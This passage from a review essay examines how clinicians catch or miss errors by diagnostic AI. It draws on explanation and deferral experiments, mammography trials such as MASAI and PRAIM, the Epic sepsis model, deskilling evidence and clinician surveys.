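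Language models raise the same problem because a long justification can take longer to check than the diagnosis took to read. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists a model's advice in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the advice. A differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors use such lists every day. The verification account plausibly explains the difference, since radiologists can compare each step with the image but find little to check in a list of reasonable alternatives. But the reasoning might also have been more persuasive when it was right. The tests with planted cues showed that sensible reasoning may leave out what determined the model's answer.

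The account fits the results for boxes on chest X-rays less well. The boxes made checking quick, but physicians did no better at rejecting wrong advice and spent less time on it. A quick check helps only if people do it, and a box may instead encourage them to find what they have been told is there. Checking can also fail because the evidence is ambiguous. If a faint shadow could be either pneumonia or an old scar, looking inside the box does not show which it is.

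Explanations of this kind also don't help clinicians catch omission errors. When software misses a cancer, it leaves no mark to inspect, so the only way to catch the error is to search the whole image, which takes as much work as reading without AI. Greengrass says that clinicians must not treat the absence of an alert as evidence against a diagnosis, but no explanation of a clean result makes that rule easy to follow.

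Afroogh and colleagues would replace explanations for users with verification by qualified experts, who would test outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. Fok and Weld's view allows for explanations that help with this. A box or a named feature can usefully point to evidence even if it reveals little about how the network works. Even an unfaithful explanation could be useful, since a patient benefits when a box leads a radiologist to a real nodule, whether or not those pixels caused the alarm. Conversely, an accurate account of the model's behaviour may not make the case easier for the clinician to judge, as the highlighted bones showed.

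### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to protect the check is to make clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the software's, as radiologists already do where software serves as the second reader of mammograms. The evidence for this approach is promising but mostly indirect. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* covers an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. People relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own assessment. Clinicians performed best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. According to HospiMedica, the findings suggest that users should have to commit to an initial hypothesis before they see the AI's output.

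The same experiment gives a good reason to keep the two judgements independent. The AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when an image had unusual features or irrelevant artefacts. If clinicians see the AI's answer first, they may lose their advantage on the images where the AI most needs correcting.

Looking at the case first may not be enough. In the experiment with boxes and typical examples, physicians had to open the X-ray before any advice appeared, but they did not have to write down a diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, they were still right only about a quarter of the time. The experiment had no group without advice, so we don't know how many of those X-rays they would have got wrong anyway, but the result gives little reason to think that looking at the image first is enough to protect physicians from wrong advice.

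Committing to an answer first also has drawbacks. The clinician has to do a full reading, so the software saves no time. People may become attached to the answer they have recorded and reject good advice, which was the larger problem in the brain scan trial. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, and a judgement-first rule raises the share of these errors that clinicians correct from 40% to 60%. They then correct 10 more errors. But if the rule also raises the share of correct outputs they overturn from 1% to 3%, they make 19 more mistakes. Whether the rule helps overall again depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

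### Showing how sure the software is

If software could show which of its outputs were likely to be wrong, clinicians would know which ones to check most carefully. This works only if the stated confidence is calibrated, so that outputs given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and if clinicians respond to it.

In the first melanoma study, by Chanda and colleagues, the screen showed the classifier's confidence along with its explanation. On average, clinicians trusted its uncertain predictions as much as its confident ones, with scores of 6.96 and 6.95. They were very slightly less confident in their own diagnoses when the classifier was uncertain, averaging 7.69 compared with 7.82 when it was confident. If the display had worked as intended, they should have trusted the uncertain predictions noticeably less. The detailed explanation may have drawn their attention away from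 the confidence level.

A confidence figure can also influence people even when it is unrelated to whether the advice is right. In the chest X-ray experiment, the researchers gave each piece of advice a random confidence between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes around the abnormality than with typical examples only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The boxes were also drawn more tightly at high confidence, so the figure may not fully explain these results. Still, the same display may affect specialists and non-specialists in opposite ways.

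Greengrass warns that a confidence display that does not reflect missing data, weak evidence or an unstable model may reassure clinicians instead of calibrating their trust. For example, a sepsis program might show 95% confidence in a low score because the patient's lactate result has not come back. A doctor would learn more from a note that the result was missing.

The best evidence for displaying uncertainty comes from Qazi and colleagues' trial, in which traffic lights seemed to help physicians. But the lights were based on ratings by other language models, so they were effectively a second opinion on the answer. Displaying a model's own uncertainty might not work as well, because physicians would get no warning when a wrong answer came with high confidence.

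### Withholding doubtful output

Software can go further and hide an output that is likely to be wrong, leaving the clinician to decide alone. Computer scientists call this selective prediction and have usually evaluated it by simulation, combining the software's answers on some cases with clinicians' unaided answers on the rest. This assumes that clinicians who know the software has withheld an answer will decide as they would without the software. The earlier worked example, in which a clinician checked only the uncertain cases, made a similar assumption.

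Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. They again used patients with acute respiratory failure, but this time they also asked the clinicians whether they would give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD. A patient could need any combination of the three, or none.

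Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a score from 0 to 100 for each disease. Three of the six cases included at least one score that the researchers had classified as potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw, in place of each potentially harmful score, a message that the model "defers to you". To continue, they had to confirm that the message did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

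To decide which scores to hide, the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses. They hid every wrong score and a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. The results below cover only the diseases with scores in this group:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
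| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores recovered 5 of the 12 points of accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them. The remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant. Unneeded treatments fell almost to their level without AI, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the scores, which was significantly higher than without AI.

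For every 100 patients who needed one of these treatments, about 11 more would go without it than if the hospital had no software. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure. A patient with pneumonia who gets no antibiotics is usually in more danger than a patient without pneumonia who gets them.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may treat only the heart failure. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, so they do not seem to have experienced deferral as just working without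 the AI.

Experience with decision support may reduce the harm from withholding scores. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used it in practice, withholding scores raised the share of missed treatments by 13 points compared with no AI. Among the 78 who had used it, the increase was 2 points. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance. A sensible next experiment would test whether it helps to train people to treat a withheld score as an open question.

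The design favored selective prediction in one respect, because it used the correct diagnosis to choose which scores to hide, and no real system has that information. A hospital's software would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would sometimes show a wrong score with high confidence. It would also hide more correct scores, depriving clinicians of good advice.

Some of the problem may come from hiding only part of the output. Jabbour and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, in which the AI gave either a complete answer or none, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong advice. Diagnostic software could hide all three scores whenever one was doubtful, so that the remaining scores wouldn't distract clinicians from the missing one. Clinicians would then lose any correct scores for that patient, and it would take another experiment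 to find out whether they missed fewer treatments.

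## Evidence from systems in clinical use

Experiments can show how clinicians respond to a wrong output, but not whether patients do better once a hospital installs the software. Radiologists learned this, at considerable expense, from an earlier generation of software.

### Early computer-aided detection

In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography. The program marked spots that might be cancer, and the radiologist decided whether any of them needed further tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. CAD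 cost more than $400 million a year.

The early evidence for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography came from laboratory studies, which measured how many cancers the program marked on selected mammograms. The results in clinical practice were disappointing. When seven American facilities adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, their radiologists recalled more women and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%, but they found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms as before.

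To address the possible objection that those radiologists were new to the software and still used film, Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four fifths of them read with CAD. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. Specificity was about 91.5% with or without CAD, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

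Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result, but they also cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion if CAD had not marked it. The British eye-tracking experiment later found the same omission error with newer software.

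The laboratory studies had measured the program's marks instead of the radiologist's decisions. According to Lehman and colleagues, CAD would at best reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. The radiologist had to act on the one useful mark and dismiss the rest. A laboratory set with many cancers makes this task look much easier than it is.

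Laboratory evidence is better at showing that a type of error can happen than at predicting whether software will do more good than harm. CAD's failure is a good reason to want trials of today's software with ordinary patients, although this software is far more accurate and may not fail.

### The MASAI trial

Breast screening now has such a trial: MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

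*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, compares reading with and without AI software. In the control group, nobody ran the software, and the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. In the AI group, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images.

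The radiologists saw the score from the start, in the list of cases and beside the image. Where marks were available, the radiologists saw them only after reading the image without them. The score, unlike the marks, could therefore influence a radiologist's first impression.

The software could not recall or clear anyone by itself. A radiologist made every decision, and could take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women shows how the work in the AI group was distributed:

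| Score | Examinations | Radiologists reading each | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The same analysis gives a rare count of how often radiologists overrode the software in practice. The software flagged 490 examinations as extremely high risk, which radiologists were supposed to recall by default. They recalled 189 of the women, 136 of whom had cancer, and overrode the software on the other 301. Recalling all 490 would have raised the total number of recalls in the AI group by about a third. Whether the radiologists were right depends on how many of the 301 women later turned out to have cancer.

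Sánchez reports that in the full trial, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved, because some would never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that are diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

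There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less reading, and the whole confidence interval is within that limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial shows only that AI-supported screening, with far fewer readings, did not miss many more cancers than double reading.

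Gommers and colleagues also found a significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Only known cancers count towards sensitivity, which is therefore roughly

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5.0}{5.0 + 1.76} \approx 74\%$$

The different denominators complicate the comparison of sensitivity. Doctors diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. The difference probably reflects a mixture of chance, earlier detection, and detection of cancers that would never have made anyone ill. The sensitivity calculation treats the extra cancers as successful detections, whatever the reason for them.

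The last possibility matters most for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. In the interim analysis, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. Lång and colleagues note that early CAD also raised the detection of in situ cancers, by 34%, without a matching rise in invasive ones. MASAI is more encouraging because radiologists also found more invasive cancers with AI, 184 compared with 165 without. Sánchez points out that none of MASAI's three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

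Unusually, the researchers hoped that the score would bias the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on examinations they knew were low risk and to miss fewer cancers on those they knew were high risk. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so Lång and colleagues concluded that the software had not introduced harmful automation bias. That rate could reflect only errors of commission. If a radiologist missed a cancer by looking too briefly at a low-scoring image, it would appear later as an interval cancer, so the later result on interval cancers is the more relevant reassurance.

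Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may rely on the software more once studies have shown it to be safe. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. Sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, did all the trial's readings at one centre, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. To estimate the time saved, the researchers assumed 50 examinations an hour, or 72 seconds each, close to the 60-second schedule discussed earlier.

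Software also changes after a trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but not to more of the interval cancers, which screening misses (44.5%, compared with 45.0% before).

### The PRAIM study

The PRAIM study tested a different arrangement on a larger scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and for each one they could use either their ordinary viewing software or a program from Vara, whose software was later certified to clear mammograms on its own. The AI group consisted of the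 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist chose Vara's program.

The program tagged 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal in the case list, before the radiologist opened them. When it rated an examination as highly suspicious, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist then judged the images unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. This feature, called the safety net, puts the judgement-first approach into practice.

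Radiologists could disregard either kind of output, and often did:

| Output in the AI group | Radiologists' response | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154,891 examinations tagged as normal | Sent 8,032 to a consensus conference anyway | 1,905 | 20 |
| 2,233 alerts shown | Accepted 1,077 and rejected 1,156 | 541 | 204 |

Radiologists found one cancer for every 2.7 recalls when they accepted an alert, compared with one for every 95 when they disregarded a normal tag. Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers found after accepted alerts would otherwise have gone undetected, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The researchers do not yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for actual cancers, but plan to find out from follow-up after two to three years.

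Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal, 30 seconds on an untagged one and 99 seconds on one with an alert. The alerts evidently made them look again. Sixteen seconds may be enough to read a plainly normal mammogram, but it leaves little time to check the tag independently.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read them. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower, compared with 2.5% lower. On these figures, having radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal found few additional cancers and caused many unnecessary recalls, though it presumably mattered to the 20 women whose cancers it found. The calculation leaves out any cancers that both the software and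 the radiologists missed.

The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists chose when to use the AI, and could see the normal tag before choosing. Some read the examinations tagged as normal in Vara's program, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave most weight to examinations that could about as easily have ended up in either group:

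| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The claim that AI found more cancers without more false alarms depends heavily on the adjustment, which reverses the result for recalls. The researchers tested their method on a placebo comparison and found almost no difference, as they should have. The result for cancer detection also held up in several alternative analyses. Even so, MASAI is the stronger study because it used random assignment. Some of PRAIM's researchers also worked for Vara.

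### Testing a workflow

MASAI and PRAIM each tested a whole workflow. In MASAI, the AI group differed from the control group in the number of radiologists reading each mammogram, the use of AI scores and marks, and the instructions about the highest-risk women. The trial cannot show which of these differences led to more cancers being detected. Lång and colleagues take the unchanged false positive rate as a sign of how important the radiologist's final say is, but radiologists had the final say in both groups. Measuring the effect of that final say would require another group in which the software made the final decision.

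Neither study tested explanations. The marks showed the radiologist where to look, somewhat like the boxes in the chest X-ray experiment. To find out whether the marks helped, researchers would have to show radiologists the same scores with and without them.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to showing what the radiologist contributes. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results while reading, and examinations with a high enough score went to a consensus conference. The first human reading therefore seems to have added little to the number of cancers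 found, but people still helped decide which women to recall.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study in which AI supported a single radiologist. The detection rate was 1.13 times as high with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but the paper advises against using this figure because the three studies addressed different questions. That seems right, since the radiologist's role differed in each.

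### The Epic sepsis model

The screening studies took place in organised programmes with specialists, planned reading sessions and careful monitoring. By contrast, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model reached hundreds of American hospitals before outside researchers had established how well it worked. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported much better performance.

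*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model in that study had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. For every 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients had sepsis, and the model flagged 23 of them, along with about 170 patients who did not have it. Staff had to sort through more than seven false alerts for every true one. The other 47 patients with sepsis depended on doctors and nurses noticing the illness without an alert.

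Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce interruptions but also miss more patients with sepsis, and the model was already missing two thirds of them.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which do not show precisely whether or when a patient had it. Billing codes therefore cannot show whether an alert arrived early enough to change treatment, which ward staff need to know.

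Tuttle and colleagues report that results from outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 (good). A hospital had to run its own test to know where it fell in that range. A nurse who learned to ignore the alerts may have been right at one hospital and wrong at another.

Wong and colleagues' 2026 study suggests several reasons for the first version's weakness, including its use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based partly on that prescription may repeat the doctor's own suspicion as if it were new evidence. A language model may similarly repeat a diagnosis from earlier notes.

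Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, it gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version. It typically flagged the cases it caught 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered the tests or antibiotics that suggest they suspected sepsis. The second version was better than the first, but most of its alerts were still false, and the study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

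Epic also advises against relying on the second version's scores during the first hour of care if the patient's blood count has not come back. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began under those conditions, so the researchers left them out. At the threshold they used, the software caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total. A clinician who knows the 60% figure but not the exclusion will overestimate how much protection the software provides.

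The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could end up with too many alerts or very few. The hospitals could not compare both versions fairly by running them without showing staff the alerts, because staff already depended on them. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

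### Loss of unaided skill

Clinicians can catch the software's errors only if they can do at least part of the task without it. If regular use weakens that ability (deskilling), their oversight gets worse even when the software and the rules stay the same. Switching the software off also becomes a less safe fallback.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which the software raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

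Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Sánchez reports that the detection rate in these unaided examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so a change in patients, staffing or workload around the same time could explain some or all of the fall. Patients who had an unaided colonoscopy after the change may also have differed from those who had one before it. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had become used to AI assistance, not because they had lost skill. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

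If the fall was real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without the software. Let $s$ be the share of colonoscopies with AI, $g$ the gain in detection with it and $l$ the loss without it. The average detection rate rises if

$$s\,g > (1 - s)\,l$$

Given a loss of 6 points and the two trials' gains of 14.4 and 8.8 points, a hospital would see a net gain if it used AI in more than about 30% or 40% of examinations, respectively. The calculation is only a rough guide because the figures come from different countries and patients. It also ignores the patients of a doctor who moves to a clinic that cannot afford the software.

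Later research has not settled the matter. Sánchez last searched the literature in August 2026 and still bases the case for loss of skill on this one study, calling it a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. Sánchez selected the review's sources deliberately and does not claim that it is complete.

Lehman and colleagues' results are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD used it for a median of 93% of their mammograms, yet they caught 89.6% of cancers without it. But early CAD placed so many false marks that they had little reason to let it replace their own search.

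MASAI could not detect a loss of skill, and its design may have helped to prevent one. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI, so they kept practising both ways. Radiologists in a region that uses AI for every mammogram would not get practice at reading without it. If the trial radiologists' unaided reading had deteriorated, the control group's results would have suffered and the AI would have looked better than it was. There is no sign that this happened, but the same bias is possible in any trial where the same people read for both groups.

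Trainees may never acquire the skill. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this "never-skilling" and suggests that trainees interpret each image before they see the AI's assessment. This is a sensible opinion, but Wu also lists AI's effect on trainees' independence as a question that still needs research.

### When nobody checks each case

Some systems act without a clinician checking each case, and others start with that check but relax it later. Errors then have to be limited in other ways, which vary considerably.

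For diabetic eye disease, the substitutes are a trial before approval and a specialist's examination after a positive result. Sánchez reports that the IDx-DR trial tested 900 people with diabetes and found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 200 of 1,000 people screened had the disease, the device would refer 174 of them to an eye specialist, along with about 74 people without it. The specialist could correct those 74 errors, but nobody would examine the other 752 people, including 26 with the disease, until their next screening, usually a year later.

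Missing some cases is tolerable mainly because the disease usually develops slowly, so another screening may catch it in time. The device can also return no result if the photographs are too poor. But repeating the test helps less if the device misses the same kind of damage each time.

Chest X-rays are harder to clear automatically because they can show many diseases, and there is usually no later screening round to catch one that was missed. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received an EU certificate in 2022 for reporting X-rays that it classes as free of abnormalities. Radiologists report the rest. Before a hospital lets ChestLink report without review, Oxipit compares the software's results with the hospital's past reports, and radiologists then check its new reports for a time. After that, the main safeguard for an individual patient is the doctor who ordered the X-ray.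 That doctor knows the patient's symptoms and can question a normal report if the patient does not improve, but may not be able to see a small tumour on the image.

The more examinations an AI system clears without a radiologist, the more disease it generally misses. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. Sending only the higher-risk ones to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The researchers calculated this from past examinations, so no woman actually missed a diagnosis. In real use, nobody would know which of the cleared women had cancer until they became ill or came back for screening. To measure how many cancers it was missing, a programme would have to monitor its interval cancers, which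 takes years, or have radiologists reread a sample of the cleared images.

A pilot in Utah that began in October 2026 reduces physician review as the AI system builds a track record. The system, from Nolla Health, can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

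These numbers can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If each prescription has a chance $p$ of containing a serious error, the chance of seeing none in $n$ prescriptions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect record would leave reasonably plausible:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 3\% \qquad\qquad (1-p)^{500} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.6\%$$

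Even with no serious errors recorded in 500 patients, the true rate could therefore still be about six in every 1,000 prescriptions. The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every error. The experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that they would, since they see the AI's choice before approving it.

After the 500th patient, checking a weekly sample of prescriptions can show that the AI is making more mistakes, but it doesn't protect patients whose prescriptions are not in the sample. Those patients are protected mainly by the AI's short list of permitted treatments, all of which are applied to the skin. A wrong choice from that list will usually do little harm, though a patient whose rash is not acne may wait longer for the right diagnosis.

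## Surveys and consultations of clinicians and patients

Diagnostic software is of little use if clinicians won't work with it or patients won't accept it. Surveys and interviews are a good way to find out whether they will. These methods can also show what people need to know about the software and whom they would hold responsible for a mistake. But they are a poor way to find out whether an explanation helps anyone catch errors, because clinicians who follow a wrong output usually don't know it was wrong.

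### A favourite explanation and many accepted errors

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to compare three explanations. Five of the clinicians specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each saw the records of ten real COVID-19 patients, with predictions of whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home.

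Two models made the predictions. The first was a Bayesian network, an inherently interpretable model that links the patient's findings through probabilities. The second combined many decision trees and was opaque, so the researchers added two post hoc explanations: a SHAP chart, which shows how much each item in the record contributed to the prediction, and AraucanaXAI, a single small decision tree that approximates the model's predictions for similar patients.

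The clinicians rated SHAP highest both for being easy to understand and for helping them decide. When they picked the most suitable explanation for each patient, the infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time. The emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the small decision tree 36%. One of them liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors follow in their heads.

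The Bayesian network came last on both ratings, which is a problem for the argument that hospitals should use inherently interpretable models. A doctor may be able to inspect a model and still make little sense of it. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that better design and more training would have helped.

The clinicians knew that some of the predictions would be wrong, and half were, yet they agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Of 100 judgements, 50 concerned correct predictions, so the clinicians must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. Their final answers were therefore right at most 64% of the time. Two of the ten clinicians had described themselves as sceptical about AI, and each agreed with 90% of the predictions they saw.

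These figures probably overstate how badly the check failed. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, and many of those cases seem to have been borderline. The clinicians did not judge the patients unaided first, so some may have reached the same answer without the software. They also saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have led them to trust the later ones.

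The study shows that clinicians can clearly prefer one explanation and still accept most of the wrong predictions when shown it. It cannot show which explanation best exposed errors, because the clinicians said whether they agreed with the predictions only after seeing all three explanations.

Bergomi and colleagues also report that SHAP agreed with the opaque model's prediction for all 50 patients, while the small tree agreed for 48. SHAP's full agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because SHAP values add up to the model's output by design.

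Clinicians' views of explanations also did not match the effects on their performance in two of the experiments described earlier. Explanations raised dermatologists' trust in a melanoma classifier with no sign of helping them catch its errors, and boxes on chest X-rays changed physicians' decisions although physicians did not find them significantly more useful. Clinicians' ratings can therefore suggest a benefit that doesn't exist or miss a real effect.

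### What heart specialists asked for

Developers seldom ask clinicians what they think of an AI system's explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 studies of AI in cardiology. Almost half of the studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns when a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. Everyone saw the same patient, with a risk calculated from seven blood values and three explanations of it:

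- A SHAP bar chart showed how much each blood value had raised or lowered the risk.
- A table of counterfactuals listed changes in the blood values that would have altered the prediction.
- An "anchor" gave a short rule, based on two blood values, under which the model predicts a high risk.

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, mainly because they could read the chart quickly. Ten ranked the anchor last, and many complained that they learned nothing new from it. Some participants thought the counterfactual table could suggest treatments, but others considered this dangerous. One cardiologist worried that a doctor might give a transfusion because the table showed that more haemoglobin would lower the risk. A change that lowers the predicted risk does not necessarily improve the patient's health. Six participants also mistook the three alternative scenarios for measurements taken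 over time.

Several requests had little to do with how the model worked. Participants wanted the chart to show the normal range for each blood value and how the values had changed. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to phone the patient immediately. Four participants objected that the anchor's risk band, from 67% to 100%, was too wide to show which patient to see first. Eight wanted more than one kind of explanation, and one of them suggested showing SHAP by default and the counterfactuals when the user clicks for them.

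Normal ranges and trends would be useful even if the model's explanation were unfaithful. They help the doctor assess the patient directly, and so check the prediction without relying on that explanation.

Eleven participants commented positively on whether the SHAP chart helped them recognise when to trust the predictions, and nine on what they learned from it about the model's accuracy. But a SHAP chart only shows how much each input contributed to the predicted risk, and cannot show whether that risk is correct. The researchers consider the model unfit for clinical use, partly because they had data on only 118 patients.

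The participants probably meant that the chart looked medically sensible. Ten said it matched their own experience, for example because it gave most weight to NT-proBNP, a substance that the heart releases under strain. If it had given most weight to something irrelevant, they might well have distrusted the prediction. The interviews could not test this, because two experienced cardiologists had checked beforehand that the case and its explanations were plausible. Researchers would have to show clinicians some bad predictions as well to learn whether they use such a chart to catch errors.

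Haas and colleagues describe a survey in which 26 clinicians preferred Grad-CAM heatmaps to another visual method, partly because the heatmaps seemed more accurate. However, a heatmap can look right without faithfully showing what the model relied on.

Five of the 15 heart specialists said that trust would come only with continued use. This is reasonable if doctors soon find out when the software was wrong, as they may with a patient whose heart failure gets worse within days. In cancer screening, a radiologist could come to trust the software long before its errors were discovered.

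### The UK's call for evidence

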